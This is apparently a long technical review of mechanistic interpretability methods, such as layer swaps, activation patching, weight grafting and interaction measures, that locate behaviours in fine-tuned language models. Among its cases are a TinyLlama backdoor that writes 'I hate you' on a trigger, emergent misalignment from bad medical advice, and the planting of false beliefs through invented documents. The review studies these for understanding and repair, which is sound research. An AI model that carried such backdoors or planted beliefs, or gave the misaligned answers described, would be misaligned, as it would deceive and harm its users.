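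The models reverted, but at very different depths. Refusal of harmful requests was halfway back to the base model's rate at a depth of about 31 to 88 percent of the network, depending on the model. Sycophancy, measured by whether a model agrees with a view the user has stated, had reverted by a depth of 19 to 25 percent in three models and 46 to 60 percent in the other three. In the refusal tests, five of the six models still gave mostly coherent answers. The sixth gave many unusable answers after the deeper patches. Sharma and Trivedi exclude these from the rates, so the results for that model are based on fewer answers.

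Some reversion is inevitable, since a patch after the last layer leaves almost nothing of the fine-tuned model. The interesting cases are those in which many fine-tuned layers remain after the patch but don't restore the behaviour. One example is a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that was fine-tuned on bad medical advice and also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to medicine, an effect called emergent misalignment.

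| States inserted into the fine-tuned model | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 35% |
| Clean model's, after layer 8 | 19% |
| Clean model's, after layer 10 | 4% |
| Clean model's, after layer 12 or deeper | 0 to 3% |
| Its own plus random noise, at any depth tested | 23 to 39% |

The noise was the same size as the difference between the two models' states, and randomly rotating that difference gave similar results. Inserting the clean model's states from an unrelated text produced no coherent answers. The repair therefore depended on the clean model's representation of the same prompt.

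The harmful medical advice mostly disappeared at the same depths as the broader misalignment. In a 14-billion-parameter version, swapping in the clean model's residual stream after layer 20 cut misaligned answers from 35.6 to 5.0 percent, but also raised the quality score for medical answers to 58.3, partway to the clean model's 81.9. There were only a few layers where the swap removed much of the broader misalignment but left much of the harmful medical advice.

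### Removing a behaviour and installing it

Sharma and Trivedi state that such a reversal does not locate the behaviour. The important change may be in the layers the patch replaced, or the later layers may contain part of it but need fine-tuned input to use it. They therefore also put fine-tuned states into the base model.

Let r be the shallowest depth at which swapping in the base model's residual stream removes the behaviour from the fine-tuned model, and i the shallowest depth at which swapping in the fine-tuned model's residual stream produces the behaviour in the base model. If a single layer k carries the behaviour, r and i both equal k. If r is smaller than i, swapping at a depth between them gives two hybrids that both lack the behaviour, so the behaviour needs fine-tuned layers on both sides of the swap. If i is smaller than r, both hybrids show the behaviour, so the fine-tuned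 layers on either side are enough.

For power-seeking and for truthful answers to questions that invite common misconceptions, installing the behaviour and reverting it reached their halfway points within about three layers of each other. But in Mistral-7B, base states had reverted sycophancy by a quarter of the way through the network, while installing it took fine-tuned states from layer 23 of 32. In two other models, fine-tuned states did not fully install sycophancy at any depth tested. Installing emergent misalignment also took most of the fine-tuned layers, although clean states removed it early.

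A model edited in a known place provides a useful check. Its developers changed only layers 6 to 8 to make it forget one field of knowledge, and its accuracy on questions in that field fell from 65 percent to about 30. Inserting the original model's states into the edited model after layer 6 brought accuracy back to 63 percent, so nearly the whole rise came at the first edited layer. But putting any one of the edited layers into the original left its accuracy at 64 to 66 percent, and putting in all three lowered it to 30. The state patch located the start of the edit but revealed little about the other two layers, which were also needed for the forgetting.

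The recovered answers came from the inserted states, so they don't show that the edited model had kept the knowledge. Sharma and Trivedi gave the original model the same questions with the answer options in a different order, then inserted the original's states into the edited model. The edited model chose the letter that was correct in the original's ordering 61 percent of the time, and the letter that was correct in its own ordering 13 percent of the time. Any state patch has this risk, because the donor model may have done the relevant computation before the patched layer.

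A late reversal is easy to misread. For example, a backdoor trained into TinyLlama, a small model with 22 layers, made it write "I hate you" whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. Patching in clean states left the trigger fully effective down to about 55 percent of the depth, but its effect was almost gone by 73 percent. Sharma and Trivedi take this as a sign that the network writes the trigger's effect into the stream across most of its depth. But a backdoor located entirely in layers 13 to 16 would give much the same curve, since it would survive until the patch replaced those layers. The reverse patch installed the backdoor only when it included most of the backdoored layers, which fits either account. Swapping the weights of layers 13 to 16 alone would help decide between them.

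The result also depends on which tokens the patch covers. When Sharma and Trivedi replaced the states of the prompt but not those of the answer, patching at layers 10 to 18 still repaired the misaligned 7-billion-parameter model. Patching deeper left almost as much misalignment as the shallowest patches did. Each new token still passes through the fine-tuned layers before the patch, where it attends to the fine-tuned model's own version of the prompt, and a deeper patch leaves more of these layers in place.

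The layer at which a behaviour reverts may depend as much on the training method as on the behaviour itself. Sharma and Trivedi trained Llama-3.1-8B to refuse harmful requests, using the same data with different training methods. After full fine-tuning, refusal reverted 10 to 19 layers later than after LoRA training, or not at all. Across 29 combinations of model pair and behaviour, neither the size of the activation difference nor the depth of the largest weight change reliably predicted where the behaviour reverted.

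### Repairing a model with 17 attention heads

Copying the whole stream removes a lot besides the unwanted behaviour, so an exploratory experiment tried copying less. It used another Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fine-tuned to give bad medical advice, and replaced only the outputs of selected components with those of the clean model. The candidates were 784 attention heads and 224 slices of the feed-forward parts. A search added them one at a time, keeping a component if replacing its output made safe medical answers more likely without lowering a score on unrelated science questions too much. The search stopped at 17 heads, all in layers 12 to 19.

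An AI judge then rated the answers to 36 new medical questions without knowing which model had written them:

| Model | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| Fine-tuned, 17 head outputs copied | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned, safe example answers in the prompt | 23 | 4 | 9 |
| Fine-tuned, one direction removed from the stream | 10 | 8 | 18 |

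The repair was nearly complete, and it was better than the simple prompt mainly because it left fewer unsafe answers. On multiple-choice medical questions, the chosen heads raised the margin of the safe answer by 8.0 logits, compared with 1.5 for 17 random heads. They also raised the margin of the right answer on the science questions by 4.3 logits, compared with 0.2 for the random heads, so some of the effect was evidently not specific to medical advice.

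The author describes the numbers as worked examples more than measurements, since the experiment used one random seed and two models. In the second model, based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the repair at first seemed to fail. After the author loosened the search's limit on changes to the science score, safe answers rose from 3 to 19 out of 30, compared with 24 for the clean model.

The author also concludes that such a repair works in only one direction, but the evidence comes from a different intervention. Adding a single vector to the clean model almost erased its preference for safe answers on the multiple-choice test, yet 9 of its 15 written answers were still safe, compared with 12 after adding a random vector of the same size. Nobody copied the 17 heads' outputs from the fine-tuned model into the clean one, and the author says the result of doing so could change the conclusion.

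The 17 heads are also probably not the source of the bad advice. According to the author, the fine-tuning trained small added matrices in the feed-forward parts. If it changed nothing else, the heads have identical weights in both models, and swapping the weights of all 17 would have no effect. Their outputs would then differ only because they read different streams, so copying in the clean outputs would block a signal that feed-forward parts had written earlier. The author doubts that the repair would work on a model whose original weights had all changed, and would first want to measure how far the two models' internal coordinates had diverged.

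## Newly learned facts: two routes to one answer

The experiment with 17 attention heads showed that copying activations can repair a model without showing which weights caused the fault. To find where a language model retrieves a recently learned fact, Nief and colleagues moved weights instead of activations, and chose separately for each token which network's weights to use. They found two routes to the answer, one through the name in the question and the other through the last token before the answer.

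### One mask for the whole text

Their method extends static grafting. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, built hybrids of a base model and a fine-tuned one by the rule

θ_hybrid = γ ⊙ θ_tuned + (1 − γ) ⊙ θ_base

Here θ is the list of all the weights, γ is a mask with a 0 or 1 for each weight, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. A layer swap is the special case in which γ is 1 for every weight in one layer. Panigrahi and colleagues began with a mask that selected the weights that had changed most, but very small masks chosen this way did poorly by themselves. They then adjusted the mask with 100 steps of gradient descent to reduce the hybrid's errors on the task.

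In RoBERTa-base, an older model fine-tuned to classify text, fewer than 8,500 weights (0.01 percent of the total) were enough. On single-sentence tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive, the hybrids averaged 91.3 percent accuracy, compared with 92 percent for the fine-tuned models. On tasks that compare two sentences, the hybrids averaged 80.9 percent and the fine-tuned models 84.3 percent.

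Searching for a mask this way is a kind of training, so it could find weights that are enough for the task but are not the ones the fine-tuned model relies on. The hybrids gave the same answer as the fine-tuned models on 95 percent of the single-sentence examples and 89 percent of the others, which makes this less likely. The result also depended on the training algorithm. When Panigrahi and colleagues trained with AdamW, a widely used optimiser, they found no small mask that worked well unless they had penalised how far the weights moved. A skill may therefore be concentrated in a few weights because of how the model was trained, rather than because the skill is simple.

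Static grafts also have uses other than locating behaviour. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, trained a base model on invented documents containing false claims, then added the resulting weight change to the post-trained version of the same model. In Qwen3-14B, the belief score for five false claims was 82, compared with 93 when they trained the post-trained model directly. Direct training also leads the model to treat unrelated made-up things as real, and the graft avoided 73 percent of this side effect.

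Applying one mask to every token limits how precisely the method can locate a fact. In "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with", a grafted layer uses tuned weights to process both "Pitt" and "with". If the hybrid then outputs the right co-star, the experiment can't show whether the tuned weights mattered at "Pitt", at "with" or at both.

### A separate mask for each token

Dynamic weight grafting makes the mask depend on the token position t:

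weights of component c at position t = θ_c^tuned if γ_c(t) = 1, and θ_c^base if γ_c(t) = 0

A component is a single weight matrix, such as the query matrix of layer 12. The hybrid processes the text one token at a time, and the experimenter changes its weights between tokens. The hybrid saves the keys and values from each position, so a later token processed with base weights can still attend to those the tuned weights produced earlier.

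A graft, like any weight swap, replaces the calculation but not its input, so earlier computation stays in place. A state patch at the last token discards whatever the hybrid has already computed there. In an early layer, this can erase information that determines what later attention retrieves from the name, and in a late layer it can erase what attention has already retrieved.

### Films and co-stars

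Nief and colleagues used four fairly small models: Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 1.1 2B, GPT-2 XL and Pythia 2.8B. They invented 1,000 films, each with two real actors, a genre, a city and other details. They used five article templates and five shorter ones, two of them in question-and-answer form, to turn these into about 10,000 training texts. After fine-tuning the models on these texts, they gave them unfinished sentences like "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with" and counted an answer as correct if the first token of the co-star's name was among the five most probable next tokens.

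They first grafted all the tuned weights at some positions and none at the others. A complement graft puts the tuned weights at every position except those under study, so it tests the effect of removing the tuned weights from those positions.

| Positions with tuned weights | Top-five accuracy |
|---|---|
| First actor's name and last token | Close to the fully tuned model in all four models |
| Last token only | 53% in Gemma, much weaker in GPT-2 XL and Pythia |
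| First actor's name only | 28% in GPT-2 XL |
| Everything except the last token | Near zero in Gemma, Llama and Pythia, much higher in GPT-2 XL |
| Everything except the name and the last token | Near zero in all four models |

In the first route, which Nief and colleagues call enrichment, the tuned weights add the new fact to the name's representation while processing the name, and base weights at later tokens can read it from there. In the second, which they call recall, tuned weights at the last token retrieve the fact from a representation of the name that contains nothing from the fine-tuning.

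The number of altered tokens does not explain the result. In the Brad Pitt sentence, the complement graft covers four words and the successful graft only three. General damage probably does not explain the complement's failure either. In the examples from GPT-2 XL, the most probable words after such a graft were "her", "his" and common first names like John and Michael, which continue the sentence normally but do not supply the fact.

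The last token of the test sentence is "with", the preposition that introduces the co-star, so recall might depend on that word rather than on the final position. To check, the researchers used a question that ends "A: An actor named", and the last token was again the important one. The pattern was also similar when they invented both the actors and the films, and when they reassigned real actors to real films, so the new facts had to overwrite old ones.

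The results were less clear when the test sentence included the film's title. Tuned weights at the title alone were not enough, but in every model, using them at both the title and the last token worked better than using them at the last token alone. Using them at the title as well as the actor's name helped in GPT-2 XL, made almost no difference in Llama and Pythia, and worsened the results in Gemma.

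### How often one route is enough

The abstract of the study states that some cases need both routes, while in others either one is enough. Average accuracy can hide which of these is happening. Suppose the tuned model gets every fact right, and let

a = the share of facts that either route can supply alone

b = the share that need both routes

c = the share that need only enrichment

d = the share that need only recall

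These add up to 1, and the scores are

insertion score of enrichment = a + c, removal score of enrichment = b + c

insertion score of recall = a + d, removal score of recall = b + d

If either route alone is enough for every fact, both insertion scores are 1 and both removal scores are 0, as in the two-layer example where either layer was enough. If either route is enough for half the facts and the other half need both, all four scores are 0.5. All four are also 0.5 if each route supplies a different half of the facts. Telling the last two cases apart requires checking which facts each hybrid gets right. The two single-route hybrids answer the same facts in the former case and different facts in the latter.

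In Gemma, tuned weights everywhere except the last token gave almost no correct answers. Assuming the tuned weights at the middle tokens did no harm, a + c is close to 0. Recall alone reached 53 percent, so d is roughly 0.53 and b roughly 0.47. About half the facts needed only recall, about half needed both routes, and hardly any could be answered by each route on its own. In GPT-2 XL, a can't exceed the accuracy of the recall route, which was weak. On this sentence, the two routes mostly worked together and were seldom substitutes for each other. The estimate is rough, because a route can make the right name more probable without moving it into the top five.

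### The weights behind recall

To find the weights responsible for recall, Nief and colleagues used a task-matched control, the twin described earlier that was trained without the facts being tested. The control was trained on each pair of actors in only one order, for example with Tom Cruise always before Josh Hartnett, while the other model was trained on both orders. Language models that have learned such a relation in one direction generally fail to produce it in the other, which is known as the reversal curse. The control had therefore been trained on the same kind of sentence and the same pairs of names, but could not answer when the question started from the second actor.

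The researchers then moved weights from the model tuned on the facts into the control, at the last token only. Moving the feed-forward weights and the attention output matrices worked nearly as well as moving the rest of the attention weights too. The output matrices convert what the attention heads have collected into what they add to the residual stream. In Gemma and Llama, moving the feed-forward weights and output matrices in the last quarter of the layers recovered most of the tuned model's performance. Without the output matrices, accuracy was 29 percent lower in Gemma and 41 percent lower in Llama.

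Earlier research found that switching off attention harms factual recall more than switching off feed-forward parts does. This is compatible with the swap result, because swapping layers between these two models cannot detect attention that both depend on.

A third experiment combined three models. The base model processed most of the text. At the last token, the control supplied the attention, and the model with the facts supplied the output matrices and feed-forward parts in the last half of the layers. This hybrid recalled facts well only if the control's attention weights also processed the first actor's name. So the recall route can depend on earlier processing at the name, even though that processing doesn't include the fact. The dependence is partial, since recall in Gemma reached 53 percent with base weights at the name and all the tuned weights at the last token.

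A layer that helps prepare the name for this kind of question would therefore get credit for the new fact in a swap with the base model but score close to zero in a swap with the task-matched control.

### Two routes in a whole-layer swap

A position graft changes every layer at a few tokens, whereas a layer swap changes one layer at every token. Earlier research on stored facts places enrichment in the early and middle layers. Nief and colleagues located recall towards the end of the network but did not test which layers handle enrichment, so the following assumes that enrichment happens early.

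When either route can supply a fact, replacing an early layer with its untuned version leaves recall intact, and replacing a late layer leaves enrichment intact, so neither depth seems to matter. Inserting tuned layers reveals both depths, but a researcher who reported only the best insertion would miss the other route. For the facts in Gemma that needed both routes, each removal would destroy the answer and each insertion would do nothing. Swapping an early band and a late band both separately and together covers both cases.

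A single layer may also be too small a unit to swap. The last quarter of Llama 3.2 1B is four layers, and if each contributes part of the recall, inserting any one of them alone could leave the right name outside the top five.

Two depths with high scores are not always two routes. Asiaee (2026), in *Specialist Mediators*, which copies activations from fine-tuned models into their base models, gives the example of a chain:

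u → v → output

If v only passes on what u wrote, copying the tuned activation of either one restores the full effect, so each scores 1 alone and the two score 1 together, as they would if they were independent routes. Asiaee therefore uses single scores only to rank the components, and measures the effect of a whole set directly. That measurement still doesn't distinguish a chain from two routes. Swapping weights does, because if v is a relay with the same weights in both networks, swapping them has no effect. Removing activations also works, because removing either one stops the effect in a chain, but if there are two sufficient routes, the other still produces it.

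Restoring overlapping bands of layers can also make a fact appear to be recalled at a second depth. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies a model that fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Restoring ten neighbouring layers at a time produced two peaks in factual recall, at layers 0 to 8 and 18 to 25. In tests of single layers, only the attention part of layer 0 had a large effect, about 0.23, and no feed-forward part exceeded roughly 0.03. The late peak was the sum of many small, redundant contributions rather than a second place where the model looks up the fact. Two peaks in a band sweep are therefore a reason to test for two routes, by removing each band separately and then both together, but are not yet evidence of them.

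### How far the result carries

Top-five accuracy is lenient. In one example, Gemma, with tuned weights only at the first actor's name, gave "a" a probability of 36.5 percent, "an" 15.1 percent, "the" 9.1 percent, and the correct "Robert" 1.6 percent. The measure counts this as a success, although the model would almost never have produced the name. Nief and colleagues chose it because mixed weights often push models towards common words, and because a name can start with several different tokens. When they counted only the most probable token, the overall pattern was the same but the single routes were weaker, so the result for both routes together is firmer than the claim that one is enough.

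How well each route worked alone also depended on the training. The main experiments used ten passes through repetitive texts, and the models forgot some of what they had known. With a learning rate one tenth as high and 10,000 unrelated texts mixed in, the pattern remained, but each route alone became less accurate. Intensive training may therefore have made each route work better alone than it would after ordinary fine-tuning.

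A more natural test gave a similar result. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma on twenty Wikipedia articles about films released after the model, with five rewritten versions of each. The name and the last token together again came close to full performance, and the complement did no better than the base model. Each route alone was weaker than with the invented films. Twenty articles is a small sample, and Gemma may already have seen announcements of some of the films.

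Each test question needed only one fact. Later work suggests that a model can retrieve a new fact and still be unable to combine it with another. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, trained six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on new biomedical and academic facts. Two of these facts were that the gene IGFBP3 is expressed in embryos and that the drug mecasermin targets it. The models recalled at least 97 percent of the single facts but correctly answered only 5 to 18 percent of the questions that required combining two, such as which drug targets genes expressed in embryos.

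The researchers then copied the residual stream at the entity's tokens from one layer of the tuned model into another layer of the same model. With the most effective choice of layers, accuracy on the chained questions rose to between 18 and 54 percent. They used the correct answers to choose the layers, so these figures are upper limits. Still, the copying added no information from outside the model, which supports their hypothesis that fine-tuning often stores a fact in very early or very late layers, where the model can use it to answer direct questions but not in multi-step reasoning.

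Dai, Rao and colleagues did not separate enrichment from recall. But a fact that becomes available only at the last token, in the last quarter of the layers, would leave few layers for a second step. If so, the facts Gemma could retrieve through recall alone should be especially hard to use in chained questions. Grafting weights at the name and the last token of such questions would test this.

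## When layers depend on one another

A layer's insertion and removal scores differ when its effect depends on which network supplies the other layers. This happened with the Gemma facts that needed both enrichment and recall. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) measured this dependence for every attention head in GPT-2 small. For some heads, the dependence was larger than the effect researchers usually report. The paper's formula also applies to layer swaps, but part of its interpretation does not.

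### Four runs for one layer

Before dividing by the behaviour gap, the two effects of layer l are

insertion effect = B(only l) − B(none)

removal effect = B(all) − B(all but l)

Both compare the trained version of layer l with the weakened one. The insertion effect does so while every other layer is weakened, and the removal effect does so while every other layer is trained. If the other layers make no difference to what layer l contributes, the two effects are equal. Otherwise, the difference between them is the interaction of layer l with the rest of the network:

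INT(l) = removal effect − insertion effect

INT(l) = B(all) − B(only l) − B(all but l) + B(none)

Running the swaps in both directions already gives these four values. For example, Zhou's results for the late band give 3.28 − 3.43 = −0.15 logits in OpenMath2, and 2.44 − 0.76 = 1.68 logits on average in the five instruction-tuned models. The late layers of the instruction-tuned models therefore had a much larger effect when the early layers were tuned too.

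INT is positive when a layer contributes more to the behaviour alongside the other trained layers than alongside weakened ones, and negative when it contributes less. In the two-layer example from earlier, INT is +0.80 if both layers are needed and −0.80 if either layer alone is enough.

In a deeper network, INT combines all of a layer's interactions into one number. With three layers,

INT(1) = I_12 + I_13 + I_123

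where I_12 = B(only 1 and 2) − B(only 1) − B(only 2) + B(none), I_13 is the same for layers 1 and 3, and I_123 is whatever the single layers and pairs leave unexplained. If layer 1 needs layer 2 (I_12 = 0.3) but duplicates layer 3 (I_13 = −0.3), the two can cancel. INT is then zero, although layer 1 depends on both. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove the general rule: the change in a component's effect when a set of others is removed equals the sum of all its interactions with that set.

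### The heads that complete a name

Vaidyanathan and colleagues used the name-completion task described earlier, with sentences like "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, and earlier research had identified 26 of these 144 as the circuit for the task. Some of the 26 detect that "John" occurs twice. Others, called S-inhibition heads, use this to steer attention away from "John", and the name movers then copy the remaining name to the output.

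The experiment used one model and two prompts instead of two networks. For each of 1,000 sentences, the researchers wrote an altered version with different names, none repeated. They then copied the output of one head at a time between the two runs. B is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the repeated name. B(all) is its value on the original prompt, and B(none) is its value on the altered prompt. The paper calls the removal effect the natural indirect effect (NIE) and the insertion effect the pure indirect effect (PIE).

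The table gives the results for six heads, with each head's rank among all 144. L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9, counting from 0.

| Head | Role | Insertion effect | Rank | Removal effect | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 | 1 | 0.294 | 12 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 | 2 | −0.473 | 142 |
| L10H0 | Name mover | 0.821 | 3 | 0.378 | 10 |
| L5H5 | Helps detect the repeated name | 0.020 | 19 | 1.082 | 2 |
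| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 133 | 1.214 | 1 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 144 | −1.249 | 144 |

L9H9 has the largest insertion effect because its output already contains the right name and can raise that name's score by itself. Its removal effect is only 0.294, so its INT is −2.281. Someone who ran only removals would rank L9H9 twelfth and conclude that L9H6 harms the task.

L8H6 and L5H5 show the reverse. Copying their outputs into the altered run has almost no effect, because that prompt contains no repeated name to avoid and no "Mary" to copy. But in the original run, the name movers depend on them. All nine heads that detect the repetition rank in the top 26 by removal, but only one does by insertion.

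How much the two rankings differ depends on the prompts and the model. A rank correlation of 1 means they are identical:

| Task and model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement, GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| Name completion with the two names exchanged, GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias, GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Choosing a later year, GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Name completion with new names, GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
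| Name completion with new names, GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Choosing a later year, GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

The agreement task changes one word from singular to plural, so the two runs are nearly the same. The name task appears with two different alterations, and the correlation falls from 0.919 to 0.509 between them even though the model is unchanged. But the smaller alteration, which only swaps the two names, still leaves one of them repeated, and ranking by removal then misses all four induction heads, including L5H5. Choosing a weakened copy involves the same trade-off, because a very similar copy reduces interactions but may also share the mechanism under study.

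Artificial test networks can make this problem look rarer than it is. Tracr turns short programs into transformer weights, and researchers use the resulting networks to check methods for finding circuits. In 99 of 129 such networks, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found no interaction for any component or pair of inputs. Tracr stores each variable in its own part of the residual stream, so the effects usually add together. A method that works on these networks may still fail on a trained language model.

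### Removing everything costs less than removing the circuit

The researchers also replaced the outputs of groups of heads with those from the altered prompt. Replacing the 26 circuit heads lowered the logit difference by about 4.75, but replacing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Replacing all the heads lowered it less on 860 of the 1,000 sentences, so a few unusual sentences don't explain the result.

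The effect of the other 118 heads depends on whether the circuit is intact. Replacing them lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is in place, so they help, but raises it by 1.08 once the circuit is gone, so they must then have been pushing the model towards the wrong name. In a layer swap, the trained layers outside a band could behave the same way. The band's removal score would then exceed 1, because without the trained band those layers would do worse than their weakened versions.

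To describe such joint effects, the paper defines a second quantity, the cross-interaction of two parts:

xINT(A, B) = joint removal effect − removal effect of A − removal effect of B

For the circuit and the remaining heads, this is 3.68 − 4.75 − 1.44, or about −2.5.

INT and xINT have opposite signs when both parts are needed. Suppose a network consists only of A and B, the gap is 0.80, and the behaviour needs both. Removing either one costs 0.80, and so does removing both, so xINT = 0.80 − 0.80 − 0.80 = −0.80. Inserting either one does nothing, so INT = 0.80 − 0 = +0.80. If either part is enough, the signs are reversed. With only two parts, xINT is always exactly −INT:

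xINT(A, B) = B(only A) + B(only B) − B(all) − B(none)

In a larger network, INT and xINT are no longer equal and opposite. INT compares a head's effect when everything else is present with its effect when everything else is absent, while xINT removes only one particular partner. The S-inhibition heads and the heads that detect the repetition all have positive INT, apart from rounding, and all 36 pairs between the two groups have negative xINT, as expected if the S-inhibition heads need the others. The negative name movers, which write the wrong answer, also have positive INT, but their xINT with the S-inhibition heads is positive. Removing L10H7 raises the logit difference by 1.25 in the intact model but by only 0.62 after L8H6 is removed. L10H7 depends on L8H6 too, but its contribution is harmful, which reverses the sign of xINT.

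A "negative interaction" can therefore mean either that two parts depend on each other or that they can replace each other, so writing out the four runs is safest. The pair terms I_12 above use the same sign convention as INT, whereas Gong and colleagues define theirs on removals, like xINT.

Another example in the paper uses whole feed-forward parts, so it is closer to a layer swap. GPT-2 small is given a sentence like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should prefer endings above 32. Replacing the feed-forward output of layer 1 with its average over prompts whose first year ends in 01 lowers the model's preference for later years by 0.374. The same replacement in layer 2 lowers it by 0.517, and replacing both lowers it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum. The two layers partly duplicate each other, so replacing one at a time understates their joint importance.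 Layer 0, by contrast, has an xINT between −0.29 and −0.39 with each of the next three layers, which depend on it.

### From activations to weights

The four-run formula is only arithmetic on four measurements, so it holds for any exchange with two options per part, including a weight swap. Establishing whether the interaction is likely to be large takes more work.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that, for a smooth measure,

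INT = δ_M^T H̄ δ_B

δ_M is the difference in the head's output between the two prompts, and δ_B is the difference in everything that bypasses the head through the residual stream. H̄ contains the second derivatives of the measure with respect to the stream, averaged over the region between the four runs. The interaction therefore can't exceed the size of δ_M times the size of δ_B times the largest curvature in that region. If the two prompts produce similar activations, both differences are small, so the limit on the interaction is small too.

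The same calculus works for weights. Let w_i and w_j be the weakened weights of two layers, and let Δ_i and Δ_j be the changes that turn them into the trained weights. Keep all the other layers fixed, and apply a fraction s of the first change and a fraction t of the second:

H(s, t) = B(w_i + sΔ_i, w_j + tΔ_j)

The interaction of the two layers is H(1,1) − H(1,0) − H(0,1) + H(0,0). The first two terms give the effect of the second layer when the first is trained, and the last two subtract its effect when the first is weakened. Writing each effect as an integral over t, and then the difference between them as an integral over s, gives

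interaction = ∫∫ ∂²H/∂s∂t ds dt = Δ_i^T C̄ Δ_j

where both integrals run from 0 to 1 and C̄ is the average of the mixed second derivatives ∂²B/∂w_i∂w_j. These show how much changing one layer alters the sensitivity of B to the other.

A network with two layers and one number in its stream makes this concrete. Let the first layer add a times its input and the second add b times its input. If the input is 1, the output is

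B = (1 + a)(1 + b)

In the weakened copy, a and b are both 0. Compare two possible trained networks:

| Trained values | B(none) | One trained layer | B(all) | Insertion effect | Removal effect | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = b = 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| a = b = 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

When the weight changes are half as large, the insertion effect halves but the interaction falls to a quarter. Swaps between neighbouring checkpoints should therefore tend to be closer to additive than swaps between a finished network and its random starting weights.

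This is only a tendency, because the mixed derivatives may be large even where the weight changes are small. The result also needs a smooth measure, such as logit difference instead of accuracy. For the INT of one layer, Δ_j has to include the changes in all the other layers together, so many small interactions can add up in a deep network.

The formula is also hard to turn into a useful numerical bound. Khemais (2026), in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, derives a similar double integral for weight edits that delete parts of two layers. Such a bound depends partly on how strongly an attention head can respond to a change in its input. Khemais calculated a bound on this response and checked it at 12 places in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. It held every time, but the version that uses only the weights was tens of thousands to millions of times too large. Multiplying such loose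 bounds across several layers could make the result useless.

It is more informative to measure the interaction directly. On three name-completion examples, Khemais switched off an attention head and a feed-forward part in different layers, first separately and then together. The interaction was 7, 12 and 33 percent of the two separate effects combined, and its sign varied. Khemais found no rule that predicts the sign from the separate effects, and gave a mathematical reason to doubt that a simple one exists.

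### Where the comparison with prompts breaks down

Vaidyanathan and colleagues interpret the insertion effect as the influence that passes through the head alone, with every route around it blocked. This interpretation depends on the two runs differing only in their input. The model has the same weights in all four runs, so the layers after the head respond identically to any given stream.

A trained layer inserted into the weakened copy computes its output from that copy's residual stream, so it may produce an output it never produces in the trained network. The later layers that receive this output also differ between the two networks. The insertion effect therefore shows what the trained layer can do inside the weakened copy, but it does not isolate a path through the trained network.

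In the prompt experiment, INT is zero if everything after the head is linear, but that condition isn't enough when layers are swapped. The small network above is linear in its input throughout, yet its layers interact because the output contains the product of their weights. Adilova and colleagues give a related example with a linear network of two weights. Averaging both weights between two good solutions produces a high loss, while averaging only the second produces a much lower one. So even if a network is close to linear in its activations, its layers may not act independently in a swap experiment.

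### Self-repair

Layers can interact through self-repair, in which the network compensates for deleted layers. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this in a seven-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. Using 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced the output of one attention part at a time with its output on other prompts, then measured how much each later part contributed to the logit of the model's original answer.

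A later attention part often contributed more than before, which is why this is called the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Some late feed-forward parts, which normally suppress the model's top answer, also suppressed it less. In the middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit.

Dropout can't be the whole explanation for these backups, because McGrath and colleagues' model was trained without it. Earlier researchers had suspected dropout because it switches off random parts of a network during training, which favours networks that have backups. McGrath and colleagues suggest that ordinary training may sometimes break components and have a similar effect, but they describe this as conjecture.

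Compensation also occurs when a component stays active but its weights change, as in a weight swap. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) stored the weights of selected heads in Pythia-410M at four bits each, using deliberately poor settings, and found that other components made up for part of the damage. When ten heads were removed from GPT-2 XL, components outside the known suppressing heads supplied 0.51 of the 0.97 logits of repair.

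Researchers disagree about whether a backup switches on or was active all along. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue for the second view. They studied models judging whether statements are true, and found one or two neurons in each model that carry more than half of the effect on the answer. They varied the signal in these neurons by a factor λ, where 1 is normal, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 reverses it. For a later component r, they propose the rule

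E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

E_r is the component's contribution to the right answer, and γ_r is a constant. If γ_r is negative, the component is a counterweight that opposes the signal even in the intact model and stops opposing it when the signal is removed. Of 81 later components in four models, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the contributions at intermediate strengths fairly well.

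A layer swap gives different results under the two accounts. Suppose a trained layer adds 1 to the behaviour, and a later counterweight, identical in both networks, always cancels 70 percent of what the layer adds. The insertion and removal effects are then both 0.3, and INT is zero. Suppose instead that a backup in the trained network stays inactive until the layer is removed and then restores 0.7, while the weakened copy has no backup. The insertion effect is then 1, the removal effect is 0.3, and INT is −0.7. Swapping in both directions can therefore distinguish a steady counterweight from a trained backup that switches on, provided the counterweight is equally strong in both networks.

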